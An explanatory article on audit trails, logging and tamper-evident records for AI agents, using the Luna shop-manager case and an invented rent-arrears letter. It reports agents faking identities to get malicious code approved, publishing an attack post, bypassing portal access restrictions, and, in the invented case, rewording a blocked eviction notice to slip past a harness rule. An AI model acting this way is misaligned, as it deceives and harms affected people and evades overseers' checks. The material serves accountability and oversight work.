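# Audit trails and logging for AI agents that act on people

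## AI agents that act on people, and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies, public bodies and private individuals use agents to answer customers, search databases, write software and send letters. An audit trail is a record that lets another person later establish what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether anyone has altered the record. Such records matter to people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as job applicants or tenants, because these people rarely see the agent's instructions or the data it used. If they dispute what it did, they depend on whatever the organisation running it has kept.

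### How a run proceeds

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and an agent that handles letters or rent accounts works in much the same way. The harness first assembles the model's input: standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the permissions in force, some facts about the working environment, and finally the user's request.

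The model then generates its output, which in many current models begins with written reasoning called the chain of thought. After any reasoning, the model writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action outside the model, such as running a command, querying a database or sending an email. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the harness does this, appends the result to the input, and sends the full text back to the model for its next step. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a final message.

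Codex resends the history with every request, so the history exists as text even if nobody meant to keep a record. A transcript is the full text of one run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, and some steps add more to it than others.

| Step | Text it leaves |
|---|---|
| The harness assembles instructions, tool list and request | All of it, except what the model's provider adds on its own servers |
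| The model computes its output | None |
| The model writes its chain of thought | The reasoning, or only a summary of it |
| The model makes a tool call | The tool's name and the exact details of the request |
| The harness carries out the call | Whatever the tool returned, including errors |
| The harness shortens a long history | A condensed version in place of the earlier text |
| The model ends the run | A closing message |

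The record of the model's reasoning is less complete than it looks. OpenAI's servers send Codex a readable summary of the chain of thought and an encrypted block that only those servers can decrypt. An organisation that saved everything its harness received would therefore be able to read only the summary. Long runs also lose text. A model can take in only so much at once, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted version. The original wording survives only if the harness saved it somewhere else.

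The computation inside the model is not itself recorded as text. It produces the chain of thought, which may or may not describe it accurately. Faithfulness is researchers' term for how well written reasoning reflects what produced the action, and nothing in the loop guarantees it.

A complete transcript can still contain false claims about what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, using the example of an agent that books flights. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

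### What acting on people covers

An agent can act on people by making decisions about them. For example, an agent called Luna recommended that a San Francisco shop dismiss one of its workers. An agent can also message people. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Agents can also publish material about people. In February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. Agents can also open files without permission, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026 when it bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal.

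The logs change the story of Luna's case. Andon Labs, a startup, gave the agent $100,000, a corporate card and the task of running a shop at a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, rejected some for lack of retail experience and hired two people. *AI hiring humans?* in The Indian Express says some applicants reportedly did not know they were dealing with an AI. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the first dismissal in August, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

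Luna had written a staff handbook months before. Three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days could bring a written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could bring shorter hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of the model's working memory, and Luna excused one late arrival after another. Eventually someone at Andon Labs told it to look up the handbook. Luna then proposed a documented verbal warning because there was "no prior formal step on file", as quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), relaying TIME's reading of the management logs, reports that the Andon Labs employee replied that several offline conversations about the lateness had already taken place, and asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that reply.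 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, conceded to TIME that this was a leading question. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

A log containing only the final recommendation would support the headline that an AI fired a worker, but the longer exchange suggests that a person steered the agent towards that result. The offline conversations appear in that exchange only as the employee's assertion, so the log is evidence that someone told Luna about them, but much weaker evidence that they took place. Press accounts also conflict. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, while Mint reports that it had issued no warnings. Stan says the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Andon Labs says it was Claude Opus 4.8, though the shop may simply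 have changed models since it opened. A complete log that included the model version would probably settle both points.

### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trained the model, in Luna's case Anthropic. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to use, here Andon Labs. The user gives the agent instructions and is often on the deployer's staff, as at the shop. The affected person is whoever the agent acts on, and may be neither the user nor the deployer.

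The deployer, the tool provider and the affected person see very different amounts of what an agent does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the system, though it may choose not to store them. A tool provider, such as an email service or a bank, sees only the requests that reach its own service. That partial view is still useful for confirming that an email went out or a payment arrived. The affected person usually sees only what the agent sends them, such as a letter.

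### Logs, audit trails, monitoring and audits

A log is any automatic, time-ordered record of events in a system. Engineers keep logs mainly to find faults, and whoever keeps a log can often edit or delete it. An audit trail is a log kept for someone else to use later, possibly someone hostile to the organisation that made it. It therefore has to record who authorised an action as well as what the action was. It should also be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected even if nothing prevents them.

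Live monitoring doesn't require a stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging service that deletes harmful messages immediately, as opposed to a saved chat history. In 2024, some cloud providers were already offering certain customers language models with no logging, while still screening traffic for abuse as it passed. A deployer can therefore truthfully say that it monitors its agents but have no record to show someone who complains a month later. Monitoring does allow a faster response than records do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

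An audit is what people do with the evidence afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking that behaviour against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper uses "auditability" for the property of a system that makes an audit possible, and sets five conditions for it. It uses "accountability" for the goal, which is that an auditor can tell whether the system complied and who is responsible if it did not. A dashboard of prompts and tool names may be enough for an engineer who wants to know that something happened, but too little for an auditor to determine compliance or responsibility.

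### An invented example: the rent-arrears letter

The following invented case adapts a scenario from Nian and colleagues in which a company's agent rewords a blocked email and then gets a person's approval.

A housing association uses an agent to chase overdue rent. The association is the deployer, a clerk in its rents office is the user, and a tenant is the affected person. The tenant has paid her £620 rent for the month.

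1. The harness starts a run with the association's standing instructions, two tools (one reads a rent account, the other sends a letter) and the clerk's request to deal with overdue accounts.
2. The model calls the account tool. The result has two entries for the month: "620.00" for the rent and "620.00 CR" for the tenant's payment, where CR means credit.
3. The model treats the second entry as another charge. Its written reasoning puts the debt at £1,240, and it calls the letter tool with a notice that the association will begin eviction proceedings.
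4. A rule in the harness blocks the notice, because only a housing officer may announce proceedings. The harness returns the refusal, with the reason, to the model.
5. The model rewords the notice. The new version warns the tenant that she could lose her home unless she pays £1,240 within fourteen days. No rule covers this wording, and the harness places the letter in a queue for approval.
6. The clerk sees the letter on a screen that displays neither the rent account nor the blocked draft, and approves it.
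7. The harness sends the letter, and the model closes the run with a message that an approved arrears letter has gone out.

If the association's log records only the account query, the approval and the sent letter, the run looks orderly. Nian and colleagues point out in their own scenario that, without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around a rule.

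The people involved would open the record with different questions.

- The tenant would ask how the association arrived at £1,240, whether any person looked at her account before the letter went out, whom she can hold to the answer, and whether the wrong figure has travelled further, for instance to a court or a credit agency.
- The clerk would ask what the approval screen displayed at that moment. An entry that reads "approved by clerk" looks the same whether the clerk had the whole file or one paragraph of it.
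- The association would ask which model and which instructions were running, what the agent had permission to do, why the rule stopped one letter and let the other through, and how many other tenants' credits the agent had counted as charges.
- A judge would ask whether the record is complete and who could have changed it, whether the letter reached the tenant, whether the clerk's click amounted to a decision by a person, and whether the model reworded the letter to comply with the rule or to get past it.

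Infosecurity Magazine advises organisations to test such questions before anything goes wrong, by picking one agent and one consequential action from the previous week and checking whether existing records can answer them. The housing association would get mixed results. Its transcript shows the misreading, because the tool's result contains "620.00 CR" and the draft that follows gives £1,240. Answering the clerk's question requires a record of the approval screen, which was never part of the model's text, and confirming delivery requires the postal or email company's record.

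The judge's last question is harder to answer than the others. The two drafts are equally consistent with a model that took the refusal as a correction and with one that looked for wording the rule would miss. The model's written reasoning between the drafts might favour one reading, if the association holds more than a summary of it and if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at the second draft. Investigators could also restart the same model from the recorded state at step 4, change the reason given for the refusal, and see whether the second letter changes.

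## What gets recorded, at which point, and what is missed

Whether the housing association can answer the tenant depends partly on which parts of its system kept logs. An agent's action passes through several programs, and often several companies, before it reaches a person, and each can log only the part it handles. Suppose the association had also installed a gateway, a separate program that relays requests from the harness to the tools. The table lists what each log could then have contained about the arrears letter.

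| In the rent case | Harness | Gateway | Operating system | Mailing company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account entry "620.00 CR" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model's full reasoning | Often only a summary | No | No | No | Yes |
| Blocked draft | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Clerk's approval | Yes | No | No | No | Only if the harness passes it on |
| Letter going out | Yes | Yes | A network connection | Yes | Only if the harness passes it on |
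| Delivery | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The harness records the widest range of events, but only up to the tool's reply. If the mailing company accepts the letter and then loses it, the harness's log contains only the acceptance. The harness is also recording its own conduct. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed format for agent logs, treats such records as weaker evidence because the software could omit or alter entries without anyone outside noticing.

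Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log wherever an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity. A gateway could do this. It can log every request and reply that passes through it, but nothing that happens before a request reaches it. In the rent case, a rule in the harness blocked the first letter, so the draft never reached the gateway.

Moving the rule into the gateway would close that hole. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that some of them built for this purpose. It intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It stores that decision with the tool's name, the full request, the output and the time. In the developers' own tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks they had assembled, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls.

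Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That may be true of a recorder that is independent of the agent, but the association would normally run the gateway too, and its incentives are the ones that matter in a dispute with a tenant.

A gateway also misses activity that doesn't pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a computer can start programs, and those programs can open files or contact other machines without any further tool call. The operating system can log this activity. If an agent runs a clean-up script that deletes forty tenants' files, the harness may log one command while the operating system logs forty deletions. The operating system's entries are hard to interpret alone because they include file and program names but not the request that led to them. The log also covers only that machine, and encryption usually hides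 the content of network traffic from it.

The service that receives an agent's action has the best evidence that the action took place. For agents that work on cloud systems, this is the cloud company. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a service called CloudTrail that logs requests to its systems. Its guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, describes CloudTrail as a complement to an agent's own logs. In the rent case, though, the mailing company could not tell that a rule had stopped an earlier version of the letter, or that the tenant owed nothing.

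The model provider may be the only party with the full chain of thought, but it sees only the tool call results that the harness sends back, so it can't confirm that anything happened in the world.

### What an entry needs to contain

A useful entry about the blocked letter would record the time, the agent and model, the text of the letter, the rule that stopped it and any person who intervened. Two sets of documents propose standard fields for such entries.

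OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data that programs emit about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identity and version. Both were still marked as in development in April 2026. The project's *Gen AI* page has since listed the fields as moved to a separate repository, so details may have changed.

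Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless Sharif updates it or another document replaces it.

| What an investigator needs | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Part of every span | Mandatory |
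| Agent and its version | When available | Mandatory |
| Model that answered | Recommended | Optional |
| Run the entry belongs to | When available | Mandatory |
| Tool name | Recommended | Mandatory for tool calls |
| Content of request and reply | Off by default | Hashes only |
| Whether a rule refused the action | At most an error code | Mandatory, reasons optional |
| Who approved it | No field | Optional |
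| Whether the entry predates the action | No field | Mandatory |

The draft has twelve mandatory fields. The table omits the entry's own identifier, the type and details of the action, a rating of how well the agent's identity has been verified, and two links to the previous entry that help expose later tampering.

Neither format, used as written, would record enough to explain the £1,240. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. The association's log would contain a query to the account tool and a call to the letter tool, with times but no amounts. It might also omit the blocked attempt, because the convention covers tool executions and the harness never executed that call. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference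 to it in the log. This is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to keep both stores for the same length of time, or the log will refer to content that has been deleted.

Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces them with hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from the data. If the association kept the original texts elsewhere, an investigator could use the hashes to check that nobody had swapped the texts. Without the originals, the hash of a letter is useless to the tenant. The same goes for the agent's reasoning, which the draft also records only as a hash.

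AWS recommends a field for the agent's "decision rationale", which is no more reliable than the rest of the agent's written reasoning. It also recommends removing personal information before anything is stored. This protects the tenant's privacy, but it might also remove the name or account number needed to find the entries about her, unless the association substitutes a code it can trace back to her.

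AWS also warns against logging only errors. In the rent case, an errors-only log might contain the refusal of the first letter but nothing about the letter that went out, because the harness sent it without a software error.

Sharif's draft requires the agent's software to log a denied action before the action would have run. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it requires two entries for any action that changes something outside the agent, one for the authorisation and one for the result. An entry that really predates the action shows that a check took place in time. The label in the entry is weaker evidence because the recording program fills it in.

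### Five conditions for an audit

A record can be impossible to audit even when its individual entries are well designed. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which is that a particular action, in a particular context, complied with a rule or broke it, that a particular party was responsible, and that the evidence is protected well enough to rely on. They derive one condition from each part of this verdict, and Appendix B of their paper gives two measures for each condition.

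| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields the record has for each action it covers |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record reveals. Gap burden: total steps, or time, in the missing phases |
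| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions traceable all the way back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered |
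| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to signed entries. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

A run counts as auditable if seven of these measures meet thresholds that the deployer sets. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost don't count towards the test because they describe characteristics of an audit, not whether one is possible. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds and have not yet measured all five conditions together on a single deployed system.

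The paired measures detect different failures. A record that covers 90% of a run's phases may miss one step or a thousand, and gap burden distinguishes the two cases. A log can also mention every action but omit what each one did, so the coverage rate can be full while record fidelity is near zero.

For action recoverability, let $S_{\mathrm{rel}}$ be the relevant actions in the run, such as tool calls, database queries, external requests and approvals. Let $S_{\mathrm{cov}}$ be those for which the record has at least one field. The action coverage rate is then

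$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|S_{\mathrm{cov}}|}{|S_{\mathrm{rel}}|}$$

For record fidelity, let $F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$ be the fields an auditor needs in order to reconstruct the outward effect of action $s$, and $\hat F(s)$ the fields that the record preserves. Record fidelity is the average

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\mathrm{cov}}|} \sum_{s \in S_{\mathrm{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)|}$$

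The thin log in the rent case recorded only the account query, the approval and the sent letter. The fields below are a plausible choice for this invented example.

| Relevant action | Fields an auditor needs | Fields in the thin log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account query | Time, account, result | Time, account | 2/3 |
| Blocked letter call | Time, text, refusal | None | Not covered |
| Reworded letter call | Time, text, place in queue | None | Not covered |
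| Clerk's approval | Time, person, screen contents | Time, person | 2/3 |
| Dispatch | Time, recipient, text | All three | 3/3 |

The log covers three actions out of five, so its action coverage rate is 0.6. Its record fidelity is the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 1, or about 0.78.

If the association deleted the approval entry, coverage would fall to 0.4 but fidelity would rise to 0.83, because fidelity counts only the actions that remain in the log. A deployer that published only its fidelity score could improve it by logging less.

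Suppose the association kept a harness log that was complete except for the contents of the approval screen. Coverage would be 1 and fidelity about 0.93, which are excellent scores, but the clerk's defence depends on the missing field. The measures weight every field equally, while the outcome of a dispute usually depends on one or two.

In a real case, unlike an invented one, the auditor also doesn't know how many actions took place, so they can't calculate what share was recorded. Comparing the harness's log with the mailing company's would reveal some missing entries, but not the blocked draft, because it never left the harness.

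### How one missing field defeats a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to structural policies, which are rules a program can check mechanically, such as one requiring prior approval for a tool. The result of a check can be that the run complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to tell.

Nian and colleagues then prove a proposition about the third result. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide rule $\pi$. If some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from the entries for every step that could help to decide $\pi$, the rule is undecidable from that record. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires each field in $F_\pi$ to appear in at least one of those entries, and by assumption one field does not. They themselves call the proposition "not a deep result".

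Its practical importance comes from the fact that log formats apply to every run. Suppose the association's format has no field for approvals, and the association has four rules:

- A person must approve every arrears letter.
- A housing officer must approve any letter that the harness has marked as a warning about loss of the home.
- Nobody may approve a letter that they requested.
- No letter may go out on a Sunday.

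The record is enough to check only one of the four rules, the one about Sundays, so the decidability rate is 1/4. Logging ten thousand more letters in the same format would not change that. The omission would also hide a breach in the rent case, where the same clerk asked the agent to deal with overdue accounts and then approved the letter.

OpenTelemetry's fields for tool calls would leave the association in this position, because none of them is for approval. A deployer can add one, but it has to know in advance that it will need it. Sharif's draft is slightly better. It has an optional field for a person who intervenes in or overrides an action, with room for a reason and for what the agent would otherwise have done. It also defines an entry for passing a decision to a person, which must include who received it and why it was passed on. But it has no mandatory field for a simple approval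 or for what that person was looking at.

The proposition is a little too strict for compound rules. If a rule requires letters to go out on a weekday and with approval, a letter sent on a Sunday breaks it whatever the approval field would have contained. Splitting such rules into parts solves this. A bigger limitation is that many complaints are not structural. A program can check whether the amount in a letter equals the account balance if the log has both, but someone has to interpret the text to decide whether the reworded letter made the same threat that the harness had just blocked.

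### How common the gaps are, and what can be recovered

Little direct evidence shows how deployed agents score on these measures, but Nian and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They scanned six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with Agent Audit, their tool that checks code for known patterns of weakness without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which 269 (44%) were rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model, which could let an attacker extract data or run commands.

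These findings are about security, not logging. The argument is that a project that hasn't secured its tools probably hasn't met the more demanding requirements of an audit either. This seems plausible but loose, since a project could check its inputs carelessly and still keep thorough logs.

The total of 617 findings also calls for some caution, because only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of those reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the rate may differ for the six projects, but the result suggests that a raw total is not very informative until someone reviews the findings. All six projects are open source, and several are mainly research tools. The scan didn't cover commercial products,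 which a housing association would be more likely to buy.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can recover from the text alone when the logs are gone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, works on text that several agents wrote together. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a statistical pattern tied to a secret key. An investigator who holds the keys later moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against the patterns, and marks where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

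The experiments used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) to the correct agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, and the order of handovers in the final text scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity measure.

In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, the method's attribution at the level of whole agents fell sharply, to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the baseline methods. If these figures were simple accuracy, random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well. The baselines' near-zero scores suggest a stricter measure, but the method still failed far more often than it succeeded.

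The technique would have done little for the tenant, because it identifies which agent wrote a passage, and nobody disputes that in her case. It also has to be in place before the agents write anything. It can't reveal a tool's result, an approval or a blocked draft that left no trace in the surviving text. The experiments also didn't include an attacker who was trying to erase the pattern.

### What a full log still leaves out

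Logs often omit retries because they seem routine. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases of a run. Some retries happen below the harness, in ordinary networking software. If a connection fails after the mailing company has accepted a letter, that software may send the request again, and the tenant could receive two threatening letters when the transcript contains only one.

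An auditor who finds no retry in a log can't tell whether none happened or none was recorded. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Sharif's draft has markers for the run as a whole. Each run begins with an opening entry and should end with a closing one that gives the number of entries. If the agent crashes, the software must add an entry to document the gap. An auditor can use the count to detect lost entries, but not events the software never recorded.

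Approvals are recorded more often than retries, but usually in little detail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that approvals, waivers and sign-offs should be separate log entries, with reasons and scope, instead of remaining in email threads. It gives the hypothetical example of a hospital whose AI assistant drafts visit notes. When follow-up care starts to decline, reviewers need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. Similar information would help to interpret the clerk's click. If the log showed that she had approved ninety letters in ten minutes, it would be hard to call any of those approvals a decision, even though each entry would look normal on its own.

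The model's input at a given step is also easy to lose. For Luna, the shop-managing agent, only a copy of the model's actual input would show at which steps the handbook was missing from it.

Text can also enter the input from an earlier run. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found an add-on that instructed the agent to modify its memory file, which influences its behavior in later sessions. An auditor reading the log of a later session might see the altered memory with no sign of where it came from.

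Some of the context comes from decisions people made long before the run. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank whose mortgage assistant gives a customer unsuitable advice. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which standing instructions and settings were active, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In practice, this information is often scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

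Their proposed trail covers a model's life from training to deployment, but Nian and colleagues point out that it lacks entries for an agent's individual actions. An audit needs both kinds of record. The transcript shows that no rule caught the reworded letter, but only a history of the rules would show who had written them and whether anyone had reported the gap before.

Even a complete record may be deleted before someone asks for it. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the applicable rules. If the association had classed its transcripts as operational logs and its approvals as compliance logs, a tenant who challenged the letter after four months would find the clerk's approval but not the transcript showing the misread account. The model provider has its own retention schedule,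 so the full chain of thought could be deleted before the association learns of the complaint.

No agent log records what an action did to the person it affected. The association's record ends with a message that an approved arrears letter has gone out. The tenant may then have borrowed £1,240 she didn't owe, or started looking for somewhere else to live. In the invented cases from Ojewale and colleagues, the problems are also discovered outside the AI system's records, through a customer's complaint at the bank and through incident reports and chart reviews at the hospital. The association could print a run number on each letter so that staff can match a complaint to the right transcript, but it would still depend on the tenant to tell it how the letter had affected her.

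## How alteration of a record is made detectable

Suppose the tenant complains in time and the housing association still has its log. Someone in the association's IT team could remove the embarrassing blocked draft before handing over the log.

A log can mislead in four ways. Someone may alter an entry after the software wrote it, or delete one. The software may have failed to write an entry. Or an entry may have been false from the start, for example if the harness logged a letter as approved when nobody had approved it. Cryptography can expose alteration and deletion, as long as someone other than the culprit holds a small piece of the evidence. It can't expose entries that were never written or were false from the start. To detect those, an investigator needs a second record from another source.

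### Hash chains

Sharif's draft stores hashes in place of an agent's inputs and outputs. A hash is a fixed-length code that a cryptographic hash function calculates from a text. The draft requires the function SHA-256, which produces hashes of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

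Separate hashes for each entry would reveal a changed entry but not a missing one. A hash chain solves this by feeding each hash into the next. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ the hash function and $\|$ the joining of two texts, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$, such as a row of zeros. The table has three entries from the rent-arrears log, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

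| Entry | Text | Input to the hash | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account query: 620.00, 620.00 CR | 0000 and entry 1 | 7c41 |
| 2 | Eviction notice: refused by rule | 7c41 and entry 2 | e09b |
| 3 | Reworded letter: queued for approval | e09b and entry 3 | 35fa |

Suppose someone replaces entry 2 with "Account query repeated", so that the reworded letter looks like a first attempt. A verifier recalculates the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives 7c41, but the new entry 2 gives b2d6 instead of the logged e09b, so the check fails. If they overwrite e09b with b2d6, the failure moves to entry 3, because b2d6 and entry 3 together give 91ce and the log has 35fa. Deleting entry 2 also causes a failure at entry 3, which would then follow 7c41 instead of e09b.

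Harmless differences also change the hash, such as writing the amount as 620 instead of 620.00 or listing the fields in another order. Sharif's draft therefore prescribes one exact way to write out an entry before hashing it.

### Rebuilding the chain, and what a witness adds

The culprit can also overwrite 35fa with 91ce, and then every entry matches. The hash function is public and needs no secret, so the culprit can rebuild the whole chain, which takes a computer about a minute for a million entries. Cutting entries off the end of the log is even easier, because the first two of the three entries form a valid chain by themselves. A chain that only the association holds therefore does little to protect the tenant from the association. *BioFirewall*, a 2026 paper on a screening system for genetic design, treats its own log's chain as protection against accidental damage and tampering by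 unprivileged users, but not against whoever controls the log.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, describes a remedy in which a witness outside the operator's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. In the rent case, the witness would store "3, 35fa". If the association later produced its rebuilt chain, the third hash would be 91ce, and anyone who checked it against the witness's record would know that this was not the original log.

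The count is useful because the log keeps growing. If the association hands over 5,000 entries, the verifier knows to compare the witness's hash with the third entry's hash. If it hands over only two, at least one is missing.

The witness never sees the entries, so the tenant's details stay private. It has to be independent of the operator because, as Help Net Security puts it, a witness that the operator runs proves nothing to the operator's customer. Kuan has an interest in this conclusion, since he hopes to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

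The witness also has to receive the hash before the change. If it collects hashes at midnight, the association can rewrite anything it logged that day before then without detection. This delay matters a lot if an intruder, or the agent itself, edits the log minutes after an action, though it hardly matters for a complaint that arrives weeks later.

A dishonest operator with several witnesses could keep two versions of its log, each a valid chain, and send different versions to different witnesses. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposed recording system for agents, deals with this by having a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

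### Signatures and timestamps

The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a text, and anyone with the paired public key can check that the signature matches the text. An intruder without the private key can't sign a forged entry.

Signed entries are the highest of the four levels of integrity that Nian and colleagues define. But if the association holds its own private key, it can sign a rebuilt chain as easily as the original, so a log could reach the highest level and still not protect the tenant from the association's own staff. Signatures help her more once she has a signed copy, because the association can't plausibly deny having issued it. If it later signs a different version, the two copies together are evidence of tampering.

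A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. It proves that the text behind the hash existed by that time. The association couldn't obtain a timestamp today dated last March, so a rebuilt chain would have a late timestamp or none. But a timestamp doesn't prove that only one version existed. The association could have two versions stamped on the same morning and later produce whichever suited it. A witness prevents this by accepting only one sequence of hashes from each log.

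Sharif's draft makes external timestamps optional. It recommends them only at its two highest levels of identity verification, which means many agents could follow the format without them.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry of a hash chain against a witness's hash is cumbersome because the verifier has to work through every entry between the two. A tenant doing this check would need data about all those later entries, including ones about other tenants.

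A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. With four entries, and $a_i = H(e_i)$,

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a_1 \,\|\, a_2) \,\|\, H(a_3 \,\|\, a_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the association gives the tenant the entry, the hash $a_4$ and the combined hash $H(a_1 \,\|\, a_2)$. She hashes the entry, joins the result to $a_4$ and hashes again, then joins the combined hash to that result and hashes a third time. If the final hash matches the root that the witness holds, the entry was in the log when the witness received that root. The hashes do not let her read the other three entries.

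The proof needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, or $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes for $n$ entries. For a million entries, this is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one event among 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, whereas the paper's hash tree needed 3 KB. The tree also lets the log's keeper prove that the current version contains an earlier version unchanged, without sending either in full. The prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, which would be ample for agents that take seconds per step.

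The savings matter because, as Crosby and Wallach argue, a log that nobody checks isn't tamper-evident in practice. Most tenants who receive a wrong letter may never ask for a proof, so a regulator or the witness would have to request some at random.

An inclusion proof also covers only the entries that the association chooses to produce. It can show that the reworded letter is in the log, but not that the log contains no blocked draft. To rule out a blocked draft, the tenant would need every entry from the run. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that services sign receipts for the actions they receive from agents, acknowledges the same limit. Altered receipts can be detected with its log, but receipts that the log's operator withholds cannot.

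### Replacing the key after every entry

An intruder who takes over the recording computer may find the signing key there and use it to rewrite the past. Forward integrity is the property that a later break-in can't change earlier entries without detection. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined it in 1997. Soon afterwards Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a cheap way to achieve it:

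1. Before the log opens, the recording computer shares a secret starting key, $A_0$, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For entry $j$, it uses the current key to calculate a code from the latest hash, $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(h_j)$, and stores the code with the entry. MAC stands for message authentication code, which only someone with the key can produce or check.
3. It calculates the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and destroys $A_j$.

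An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only $A_4$. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to get $A_2$, so the intruder can't produce a valid code for a rewritten entry 2. The trusted computer still has $A_0$, so it can derive every key and check every code. It will also detect any deleted entries when it next receives the log.

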